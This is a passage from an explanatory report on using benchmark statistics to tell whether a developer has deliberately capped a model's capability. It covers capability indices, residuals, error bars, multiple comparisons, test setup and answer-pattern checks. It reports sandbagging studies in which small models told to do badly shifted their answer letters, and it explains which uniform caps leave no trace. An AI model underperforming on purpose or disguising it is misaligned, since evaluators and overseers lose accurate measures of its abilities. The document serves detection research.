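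The models in the comparison also affect the baseline. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that some evidence suggests open-weight developers do so more aggressively. If many of Tarn's rivals had trained heavily for a chemistry test, the test would look easier than it is, and Tarn 3 would appear to fall short even if its developer had withheld nothing. Ho and colleagues, however, think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet. That could set the baseline too low and make a capped model look normal.

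Epoch AI has since expanded the index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Comparing Tarn 3's raw score with a rescaled prediction would therefore introduce a ten-point error.

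In November 2026 Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method of fitting the equation, which produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents this as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The equation is the same. The scale now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value.

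### One residual, worked by hand

Suppose a chemistry benchmark has a slope of 1.5 on the original scale, and Tarn 3's other results put its capability 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty. Tarn 3 actually scores 70%.

1. The expected score is σ(1.5 × 1) = σ(1.5), or 82%. The residual is 70 − 82 = −12 percentage points.
2. A score of 70% has a logit of ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. Dividing by the slope gives 0.85 / 1.5 = 0.56, so Tarn 3 performed like a model only 0.56 units above the difficulty level.
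3. The shortfall in capability is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 units.
4. Ho and colleagues found that the best models of the day improved by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, 0.44 units is about nine and a half months of progress.

The trend has a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which alone gives a range of about eight months to nearly twelve. Tarn 3 did about as well on this test as a model nine and a half months behind it would have done, but this doesn't mean that Tarn is withholding nine and a half months of work.

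Converting to capability units is useful because the same gap in percentage points can represent a different gap in capability, depending on how high the scores are. If the expected score had been 97% and the actual one 85%, the gap would still be 12 points, but the shortfall would be 1.16 units, or just over two years.

The slope matters as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current values for two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract puzzles. A model at 150 on the index that fell 12 points short on each would have these residuals:

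| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score | 59% | 72% |
| Actual score | 47% | 60% |
| Shortfall in index points | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Shortfall in months | about 5 | about 2 |

The last row uses the trend that Epoch AI calculated from September 2026 data, before the Bayesian change. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best models had gained about 14 index points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. At 6 points a year, the WeirdML shortfall would be a full year. The trend may also have steepened since the September calculation, in which case a given shortfall would equal fewer months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

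A deeper objection to the conversion is that equal steps on the index need not be equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique of such scales, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, but the modelling assumptions make them equal. Months are therefore convenient for expressing the size of a residual, but they are a poor measure of how much a developer has held back.

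Benchmark scores also vary around their predicted values when nothing is being withheld. Epoch AI's equation for the standard deviation of a score is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ_b is a noise level for each benchmark. If σ_b were 0.1, a score with an expected value of 82% would have a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Tarn 3's 12-point shortfall would then be about one and a half standard deviations, which is not very surprising. Allowing for sampling error and for how many tests someone looked through to find the shortfall would make it even less so.

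### Caps that leave no residual

In the worked example, Tarn 3's capability was estimated from its other results. The published index uses all of a model's results, including any disputed low one, which lowers the estimate of C.

Suppose Tarn 3 has taken four tests that count about equally in the estimate, and that a cap reduces its performance by 0.44 units on some of them. The fit puts C near the average of what the four tests indicate, and the residuals, in capability units, are roughly these:

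| Tests the cap affects | Residual on the capped tests | Residual on the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | −0.33 | +0.11 |
| 2 of 4 | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 3 of 4 | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | no other tests |

If a model is capped on one of the four tests, its low score there also lowers the estimate of C, which hides a quarter of the shortfall. An analyst can correct this by estimating C from the other three tests. If the model is capped on two tests, an outsider can't tell it from a model that is unusually good at the other two. If it is capped on three, it looks like a specialist with one remarkable strength.

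If Tarn weakens every skill by the same amount, the scores don't reveal the cap. The fit returns a lower C, and each score matches its prediction as well as it would have without the cap. Selling a smaller model, selling one from halfway through training, or limiting how long the model may reason could have this effect if it weakened all skills about equally. More data wouldn't help, because the equation has no term for how capable the model could have been.

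A uniform cap might still show up as a low C for the model's release date. Epoch AI's trend gives 162 for a new leading model on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out, with a 90% prediction interval from about 159 to 167. That interval spans roughly seven months of progress, so a uniform cap that lowered a model's score by two months of progress could easily have gone unnoticed. Most developers also don't have a leading model. In the last week or so of April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, and Mistral released Medium 3.5, which scored 142.5. If Tarn had released a model that scored 150 that week, outsiders would have had no reason to expect 155.

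If Tarn discloses training compute, outsiders can also check whether a model has less capability than its family's line predicts for that much compute, as a capped model would. This check fails if Tarn has capped all of its models from the start by a constant amount or percentage. In Ruan and colleagues' notation, taking a constant amount off every model's capability lowers ν, and taking a constant percentage off lowers both θ and ν. These constants describe the family's efficiency, and they would already include the cap, so each new Tarn model would land on the line. Efficiency differs widely between families for ordinary reasons, so outsiders would most likely conclude that Tarn isn't very good at training models.

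The same thing can happen across a whole industry. If every developer limited its models' virology ability, the fit would overestimate D, the difficulty of the virology tests. A model would stand out only if its developer had limited that ability more or less than the others had.

The remaining possibilities are a cap that affects only some skills and a cap that appears suddenly between versions. Either can leave a visible gap, but so can innocent causes. For example, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2 in April 2026, three points below Grok 4.20, which the company had released two months earlier. The two 90% intervals overlap slightly, and a beta version may be unfinished.

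Epoch AI's way of combining results can also hide a sudden change. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosting companies, Epoch AI keeps the highest because it wants to know the upper end of what the model can do. Suppose testers ran a benchmark on Tarn 3 in February, Tarn capped the model in March without changing its name, and testers ran the benchmark again in April. The index could still use the higher February score. Keeping the highest score is reasonable for measuring capability, but anyone looking for a cap needs the separate runs and their dates.

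### Claudiness

Real models do have lasting profiles that one number can't capture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the index's raw data. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to all the benchmarks that mattered to it, with GPQA Diamond highest at 0.30. It was a general ability component again. The second gave these weights:

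| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

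The post's author first described this as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest values all belonged to Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest all belonged to OpenAI models.

The second component may be just noise. It was only borderline significant when the author compared it with results from the same analysis on random data of the same shape. The author also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models. Ho and colleagues' residuals for Claude and Gemini point the same way, but they add little independent support because they come from largely the same collection of scores.

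The author attributes the pattern to Anthropic's priorities: "they seem to be making Claude like this on purpose". As with the writing quality of GPT-5.2, "on purpose" refers to what the company chose to work on. Claudiness is therefore a useful warning against inferring withheld capability from a low score. A selective cap could make a company's otherwise excellent models score low in advanced mathematics, but here the low score has an ordinary explanation that fits what the public knew about the company.

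How suspicious such a gap is depends on why scores on different tests rise together. The post contrasts two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and scores rise together only because developers keep working on all of them. A strong model that did badly at chemistry would be very odd in the deep world, and the weakness might well be deliberate. In the contingent world, a lack of work on chemistry at Tarn would be enough to explain it.

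The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. On the other side, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. But some of these comparisons include models released years apart, and a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything. Benchmarks may agree much less on models of the same age, which are the ones people compare when they accuse a developer of withholding capability.

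### Separate scores for separate skills

Giving each model more than one score is one way to handle uneven profiles. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only that domain's benchmarks. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. If its mathematics index were 150 instead, the five-point shortfall would be a residual for the whole subject, which is steadier than a residual from any single test.

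Some features of these indices limit their use for finding caps. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each domain, so these two models' domain scores always match their general scores, even if their abilities are uneven. The scaling also makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices therefore would not reveal an industry-wide slowdown in one subject, though they can still show a sudden jump or drop by one model. Epoch AI warns against using them to compare long-term progress between domains. None of the three indices covers chemistry, so anyone who suspected Tarn would have to build one from at least two suitable benchmarks.

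The cybersecurity index has already shown one large upward deviation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known weaknesses in software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

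A cap that set a model back by seven months should be about as easy to see as this leap was, and the index is an obvious place to look for the reduction that Anthropic admitted to attempting in Claude Opus 4.7. But the Mythos interval is ten months wide, so a milder cap could go unnoticed. The choice of version and tests mattered too. Some observers had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at results from an early internal version, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests. The comparison was also with the past trend in cybersecurity, so it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was equally far ahead in other areas.

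A fuller approach replaces C with several abilities and weights them differently for each benchmark, much as Ruan and colleagues did with their components. This should predict scores better but make caps harder to find. If one of the abilities is science, a model with a science cap will get a low science value, its scores will match their predictions, and the residual will vanish. The cap would still affect the model's profile, but to notice it, an outsider would need some idea of what Tarn's profile ought to be. Extra abilities also need extra data, and when most models have taken only a handful of tests, quite different sets of values can fit the scores about equally well.

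It is also uncertain what the numbers measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asks whether the capabilities researchers extract from benchmarks are the ones they set out to measure, a property social scientists call construct validity. Kearns argues that the usual statistical models of latent ability ignore model size, which affects scores so much that the main "ability" they find is largely a stand-in for size. The first component of an observational scaling law has the same problem. That method also ignores measurement error, so it fits quirks of the particular tests.

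In Kearns's alternative, a model's size influences its capabilities, and its scores measure those capabilities with some error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, this method predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than observational scaling laws did. It could give a fairer baseline for a small model, whose low scores may be due to its size alone. But using it on Tarn 3 would require knowing the number of weights, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

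### A developer's own index

Developers can draw on results that outsiders never see. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the method, describes how Anthropic used a version of the index to track capability over time in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic compares the slope of the trend before and after a given point to see whether progress has sped up.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own tests. *Epoch AI*, a companion page to that summary, says the internal version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. With an index like this, a company can score a model before and after adding a restriction and measure a uniform cap directly as the drop in C. Outsiders couldn't measure the cap by subtracting Epoch AI's public score for a released model from Anthropic's internal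 score for an unreleased one. Too few results connect the internal tests to the public ones for the scores to be directly comparable.

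## Checking that the gap is not chance or a measurement error

Tarn 3's hypothetical 12-point shortfall in chemistry may be due to chance or a measurement error rather than anything Tarn did. An analyst should first check whether chance could explain the gap, because that takes only a calculator, and then ask how many other scores people looked at before finding this one. Checking the test for faults comes later because it can mean paying to rerun the whole benchmark.

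### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a small selection from all the questions its writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a score as an estimate of how the model would do on that much larger pool. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the true value by luck. For questions marked right or wrong, it is:

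**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of questions the model got right and n is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021, or about 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 86% to 94%.

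When an analyst subtracts one model's score from another's, chance errors in both scores affect the result. If two models each score about 90%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3 points. Two equally good models would differ by 6 points or more about one time in twenty.

Shorter tests are less precise. If Tarn 3's chemistry test had only sixty questions, an expected score of 82% would have a standard error of 5 points. Scores also vary around the baseline for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points in the earlier example. The combined standard deviation is √(7.7² + 5.0²) = 9.2 points. The 12-point shortfall would then be 1.3 standard deviations, and about one uncapped model in ten would fall that far short.

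Even this standard error can be too small, because the formula treats every question as independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. A chemistry test that asks ten questions about one reaction has the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the 2.1 points above, the correct standard error would be between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

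A model can also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise, and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions on the test. Prediction noise alone can be large. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 64 runs of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same tests with the same settings. Its GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 61.1% to 75.8%, with an average of 67.4%. Its scores on the thirty questions of the 2024 AIME ranged from 60.0% to 83.3%. Someone who saw only the best run and then the worst could easily have concluded that the developer had weakened the model in between.

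Averaging many runs shrinks prediction noise. It does nothing about data noise, because each run uses the same questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose Tarn 3 gets 170 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right and a rival gets 182, a gap of 6 percentage points. An analyst who has only these totals would calculate a standard error of 3.1 points for the gap. The gap is therefore 1.93 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance.

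Now suppose the analyst can see every answer. The two models were both right or both wrong on most questions. The rival alone was right on 14, and Tarn 3 alone was right on 2. Pairing the answers question by question lowers the standard error of the gap to about 2 points, so the 6-point gap is about three standard errors wide. If the split had been 26 to 14, the gap would still have been 6 points, but pairing would barely have changed its significance.

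Paired comparison works because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. If the test happens to contain too many hard questions, both scores suffer, and the bad luck mostly cancels when the analyst compares them question by question. The general formula is:

**SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)**

When two models each score 90%, the standard error (SE) of the gap between them is 3 points if their results on individual questions are uncorrelated. It falls to about 2 points if the correlation (r) between those results is 0.5.

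Wang calculates how large a gap between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them. Without pairing the answers or averaging over many runs, the gap must be at least 11 points. Doing either cuts this to 8 points, and doing both cuts it to between 2 and 4.

A test can still miss a real difference that is only just large enough to be significant, so Miller also calculates the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. For a 198-question test, under plausible assumptions about question difficulty, that gap is 13.2 points when each model answers each question once and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. If Tarn 3 were really 12 points worse than a rival, a single run of a test that size would miss the difference more than one time in five.

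Leaderboards often publish totals without the individual answers. Wang reports, from comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A reader can therefore estimate the standard error of the difference from the total alone, although its exact value depends on the individual answers.

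Pairing is especially useful when outsiders suspect that Tarn weakened the model between February and April, because both versions can answer the same questions. It helps less when the analyst compares Tarn 3 with a baseline calculated from other benchmarks, because that baseline has no answers to pair with Tarn 3's. Rerunning the test also doesn't reduce the baseline's own uncertainty.

### How many scores did somebody look at?

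These calculations treat the chemistry score as the only one anyone examined, but a person who finds an odd result has usually seen many normal ones first.

Ho and colleagues fitted their capability equation to 1,324 scores. If the residuals followed a normal distribution, about 30 of those scores would be at least two standard deviations below their baselines by chance alone, and about two would be at least three below. The equation's typical error was about 10 points, so roughly 150 scores would fall short by 12 points or more. Anyone who searched the whole table for suspicious gaps would find plenty, even if no developer had ever capped a model.

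The problem remains even when the search covers only one model. If Tarn 3 has scores on 20 independent tests, the probability that at least one is at least two standard deviations below its expected value by chance is 37%.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) measured the same effect in comparisons between models. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models taking a 400-question test and applied the usual 5% threshold to each of the six pairs. At least one pair differed "significantly" in 19% of the simulated tests. The paper also includes real results from six small open-weight models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic subjects. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and three did afterwards.

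The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, it reduced false alarms to 4%. For someone who searches all 1,324 scores, a 5% threshold becomes 0.004%, and a score must be about four standard deviations low to count as a shortfall. A search through Tarn 3's 20 scores would require 2.8 standard deviations. A mild cap will rarely produce a gap that large, so the corrected test will usually miss it.

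Preregistration reduces the correction needed for multiple comparisons. An analyst publishes the claim, the tests and the threshold before seeing the results, so everyone knows how many comparisons there were. If the claim about Tarn 3 names three chemistry tests in advance, the corrected threshold for each is only 2.1 standard deviations. The score that prompted the claim can't be one of the three, because people noticed it for being low. If it was low by chance, scores on new chemistry questions should mostly be back near the baseline. Rerunning the original sixty questions would be a weaker check, since any bad luck in the choice of questions would recur.

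Corrections also depend on how often extreme results occur. Very large deviations are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions than in the normal distribution, or bell curve. The table compares the normal distribution with a standard heavy-tailed one, Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation. It shows how many low scores to expect among 1,324 when nobody is withholding anything.

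| Shortfall | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 standard deviations | 30 | 31 |
| At least 3 standard deviations | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| At least 4 standard deviations | 0.04 | 3.2 |

The bell curve and the heavy-tailed curve are nearly indistinguishable at two standard deviations. At four, where the Bonferroni threshold falls, the bell curve would almost never produce a false alarm, while the heavy-tailed curve would produce about three.

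Nobody has shown that benchmark residuals follow a normal distribution. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether their residuals were normal, to justify the random noise they added to a simulation of capability trends. Three of the tests found a departure from normality and one did not. Some extreme residuals are also to be expected, because a crashed test run or a misread answer format can lower a score by thirty points. The largest gaps in a table, which attract the most suspicion, may therefore be the ones most likely to come from measurement errors.

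### Differences in setup

Two testers can report results on the same benchmark after running it with different prompts and settings. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* looks at four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and finds that each uses a different prompt. The programs also differ in their default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. These differences may not have mattered much in this case. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within what chance would produce on 198 questions.

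Sun and colleagues found larger effects in a more controlled experiment. They took 20 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, ran each test 64 times, averaged the results, and then changed one setting at a time. Repeating the experiment with the same settings shows how much of the change in scores was noise.

| What changed | Tests | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
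| Nothing | All three | 0.0 to 1.4 |
| Order of the option letters | GPQA Diamond | 5.0 to 16.0 |
| Position of the correct answer | GPQA Diamond | 1.1 to 12.4 |
| Version of the question file | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Instruction before or after the question | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.0 to 3.0 |
| Number of processors sharing the model | All three | 0.0 to 2.2 |

Some evaluation software makes option A the correct answer every time by default, and the models generally did best with that arrangement. With it, the 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model averaged 67.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with DeepSeek's published figure of 62.1%. If an outsider tested Tarn 3 with shuffled options but took its rivals' scores from tests without shuffling, Tarn 3 could fall several points behind for that reason alone. These models were fairly small, though, and the strongest commercial ones may be less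 sensitive to the order of the options.

Agent benchmarks, in which the model carries out a long task with tools, leave more room for differences in setup. One such difference is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

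The computer an agent works on also affects its score. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with six different allowances of memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but extra memory also let the model succeed with approaches that had been too demanding, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

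Epoch AI also ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies and found that some cut answers off early or returned empty ones. The experiment counted each request rejected by an overloaded host as a wrong answer, which lowered some scores substantially. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before reporting scores on its public leaderboard. In one case, Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning setting that testers had sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss performed equally well at low, medium and high reasoning levels, which an outsider might have mistaken for a secret limit on reasoning.

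Hosts also served a recently released model noticeably worse than an established one. This is a problem for judging a new model quickly, because suspicions tend to start in the first few days after release, when its scores are least reliable.

Token limits can also distort scores. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete GPQA Diamond properly, and some hosts allow fewer. Testers therefore need to check how many answers the limit cut off. They also need to separate refusals from wrong answers, as Claude Fable 5's scores showed.

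Benchmarks, like models, can change while keeping the same name. In the original version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, and Epoch AI rescales the old scores to allow for them. Comparing a raw score on the original version with a score on the corrected one could therefore show a large gap.

Contamination is harder to correct. A model is contaminated if its training data included the benchmark's questions or answers, so its score partly reflects memorization. Agents with internet access can also find the answers online during the test. Rivals that are contaminated, or that trained heavily for the test, can make Tarn 3 look weak by comparison. If Tarn 3's training data included an old set of questions and it was then tested on a new set, its score would drop as though Tarn had capped the model's capability.

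Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect, in which developers tune their models for the benchmarks they advertise. They estimated each model's capability once from benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported and once from benchmarks that no major developer had reported. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, which is equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the industry as a whole, but one contaminated model could easily go unnoticed in an average.

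The tester should run Tarn 3 and its closest rivals through the same software in the same week, using the same question file, shuffled answer options and a token limit that none of the models reach. The tester can also read a few dozen of Tarn 3's answers that were marked wrong. If the chemistry is right and the grader has misread the formulas, grading errors explain the gap.

### Comparing a developer's figures with independent ones

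If a developer tested a stronger version of a model than the one it sells, its published score would be higher than outsiders could reproduce. Developers could also inflate their scores by more ordinary means, such as asking a model each question many times and keeping the most common answer. Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores would reveal either practice if the effect were large enough.

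The comparison covered eight developers, using the best model from each for which Epoch AI had its own result. Each difference was judged against the standard error of Epoch AI's measurement.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
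| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was significant, and the largest was exactly one standard error. Six of the eight developers' scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but by an average of less than 1.5 points. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance 29% of the time. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed.

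The comparison could have missed a small cap on the public version, because a developer's score had to differ from the outside score by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. A paired test could have detected smaller differences, because both sides tested the same model on the same 198 questions, and pairing would have removed the chance variation from the choice of questions. Neither test would have detected a cap applied before the developer ran its own tests, because both scores would have been equally low.

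### Patterns that don't need a baseline

Some signs of deliberate underperformance can be seen in the answers alone, without estimating what the model should have scored. The clearest is a score below random guessing, since a test-taker generally has to know something about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

Forensic psychologists use this idea to examine people who may be faking an injury or memory loss. In a symptom validity test, the person chooses between two answers to each question and guesses if they don't know. Someone with a real impairment should get about half right. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a version for criminal defendants who claim to remember nothing. The examiner asks about details of the crime and offers a true answer and a plausible false one. On a fifty-question test, someone who guessed every answer would get 18 or fewer right only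 about 3% of the time.

Psychologists don't rely on the below-chance rule alone, because it misses many fakers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the rule catches 40 to 60% of pretenders and clears about 95% of genuine cases. Nearly half of the pretenders deliberately mix right and wrong answers. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains that the widely used Test of Memory Malingering instead flags scores below about 45 out of 50, because the test is much easier than it looks. But setting that cutoff requires knowing how people with real impairments score, so it is a kind of baseline.

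Orthey and colleagues tested whether people who mix right and wrong answers to look like they are guessing can be detected. They asked 73 people with normal colour vision to fake red-green colour blindness while picking the green square from a red and green pair 100 times. People who try to look random tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In the standard version of the test, counting the switches distinguished the fakers from simulated guessers, but not reliably. Given one faker and one guesser, it would have identified the faker about 69% of the time.

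The below-chance rule has a narrow use on benchmarks. On 198 questions with four options each, a model must score below about 20% to be significantly worse than guessing. Tarn 3 scored 70%, far above that. The rule could matter for a smaller set of questions on a dangerous topic, provided the tester first removes refusals and unreadable answers. These can push a score below chance even when the model isn't avoiding correct answers, as can a wrong answer key.

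Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the rule on three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, which gave 24,000 answers across the three models. One instruction told the model to underperform as if it were much weaker. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli preregistered the study, used a Bonferroni correction and decided in advance that the method would look promising only if at least three of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance.

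None of them was. The lowest score under the instruction to underperform was 15.6%, by Llama on law questions. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored that instruction, although they were able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%.

Llama did get worse when asked to do badly, by favouring certain letters. It chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, whatever the question was. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, it scored about 33 points higher when asked to do badly.

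MMLU-Pro's answer lists might have caused that pattern, so Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, repeated the experiment with 2,000 questions and rotated the options. The study used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each model chose among the ten letters, where 1 means equal use of all ten and 0 means always choosing the same one. When Llama was told to underperform, its normalised entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions in their original order and 49.9% after the rotation. With the options rotated, it scored 72.1% when E was correct and 4.3% when A was correct.

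The preregistered test still failed, because Cacioli had predicted that Llama would choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. The study therefore reports the main result as ambiguous. Llama's overall preference for E and F was stable, but the questions on which it chose them changed. Qwen and Phi showed no comparable shift in the letters they chose.

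Outsiders with a paid account can easily count how often a model chooses each answer letter. But the evidence so far comes from one small model that was openly told to do badly, and nobody knows how often other prompts would skew a model's answers. Models can also favour certain letters without being told to do badly. In Cacioli's first study, Phi chose J for 18.8% of its answers under normal instructions. A skew is therefore more informative if it appears only on the suspect topic and remains after the answer options are shuffled.

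Scores that bunch just under a threshold are another possible sign. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% on a hacking test, and Tarn's last eight models all scored between 45% and 50%. If scores just above and just below the line were equally likely, the chance of all eight landing below it would be 1 in 256. But that assumption may be wrong. Tarn may be releasing only the models that score below the line, which would be a different kind of withholding, or the test may contain so many faulty questions that no model can score much above 50%. If the test is at fault, other developers' models should be stuck at the same level. The pattern also takes many releases to appear, and few developers have that many comparable scores on one test.

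Underperformance can be tuned to look ordinary, so a normal pattern of scores and answers does not prove that a developer is withholding nothing.

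## When a non-reasoning model scores unusually well

An unusually high score can also make outsiders suspect that a developer is withholding capability. Suppose Tarn 3 scores 85% on a graduate-level science test in non-reasoning mode, while rival models score about 60% in theirs. In reasoning mode the rivals reach 75%, a gain of 15 points. Tarn 3 reaches 92%, a gain of only 7. Someone who suspects Tarn might argue like this:

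1. Tarn 3 does very well without reasoning.
2. Reasoning normally adds a large gain.
3. Tarn therefore has, or could easily make, a reasoning version far better than the non-reasoning one.
4. The reasoning version that Tarn sells is only slightly better.
5. Tarn must therefore be capping it.

The same argument can start from a developer that sells no reasoning version at all.

The conclusion follows only if four things are true: the model really scored 85% without reasoning, reasoning should have added much more than it did, Tarn could readily have released a better version, and a cap is the reason it didn't. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%.

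### Reasoning under another name

"Non-reasoning" is a product setting, and a model in that setting may not answer straight away. It usually skips the separate chain of steps before the answer, but it can still work through the problem in the answer itself.

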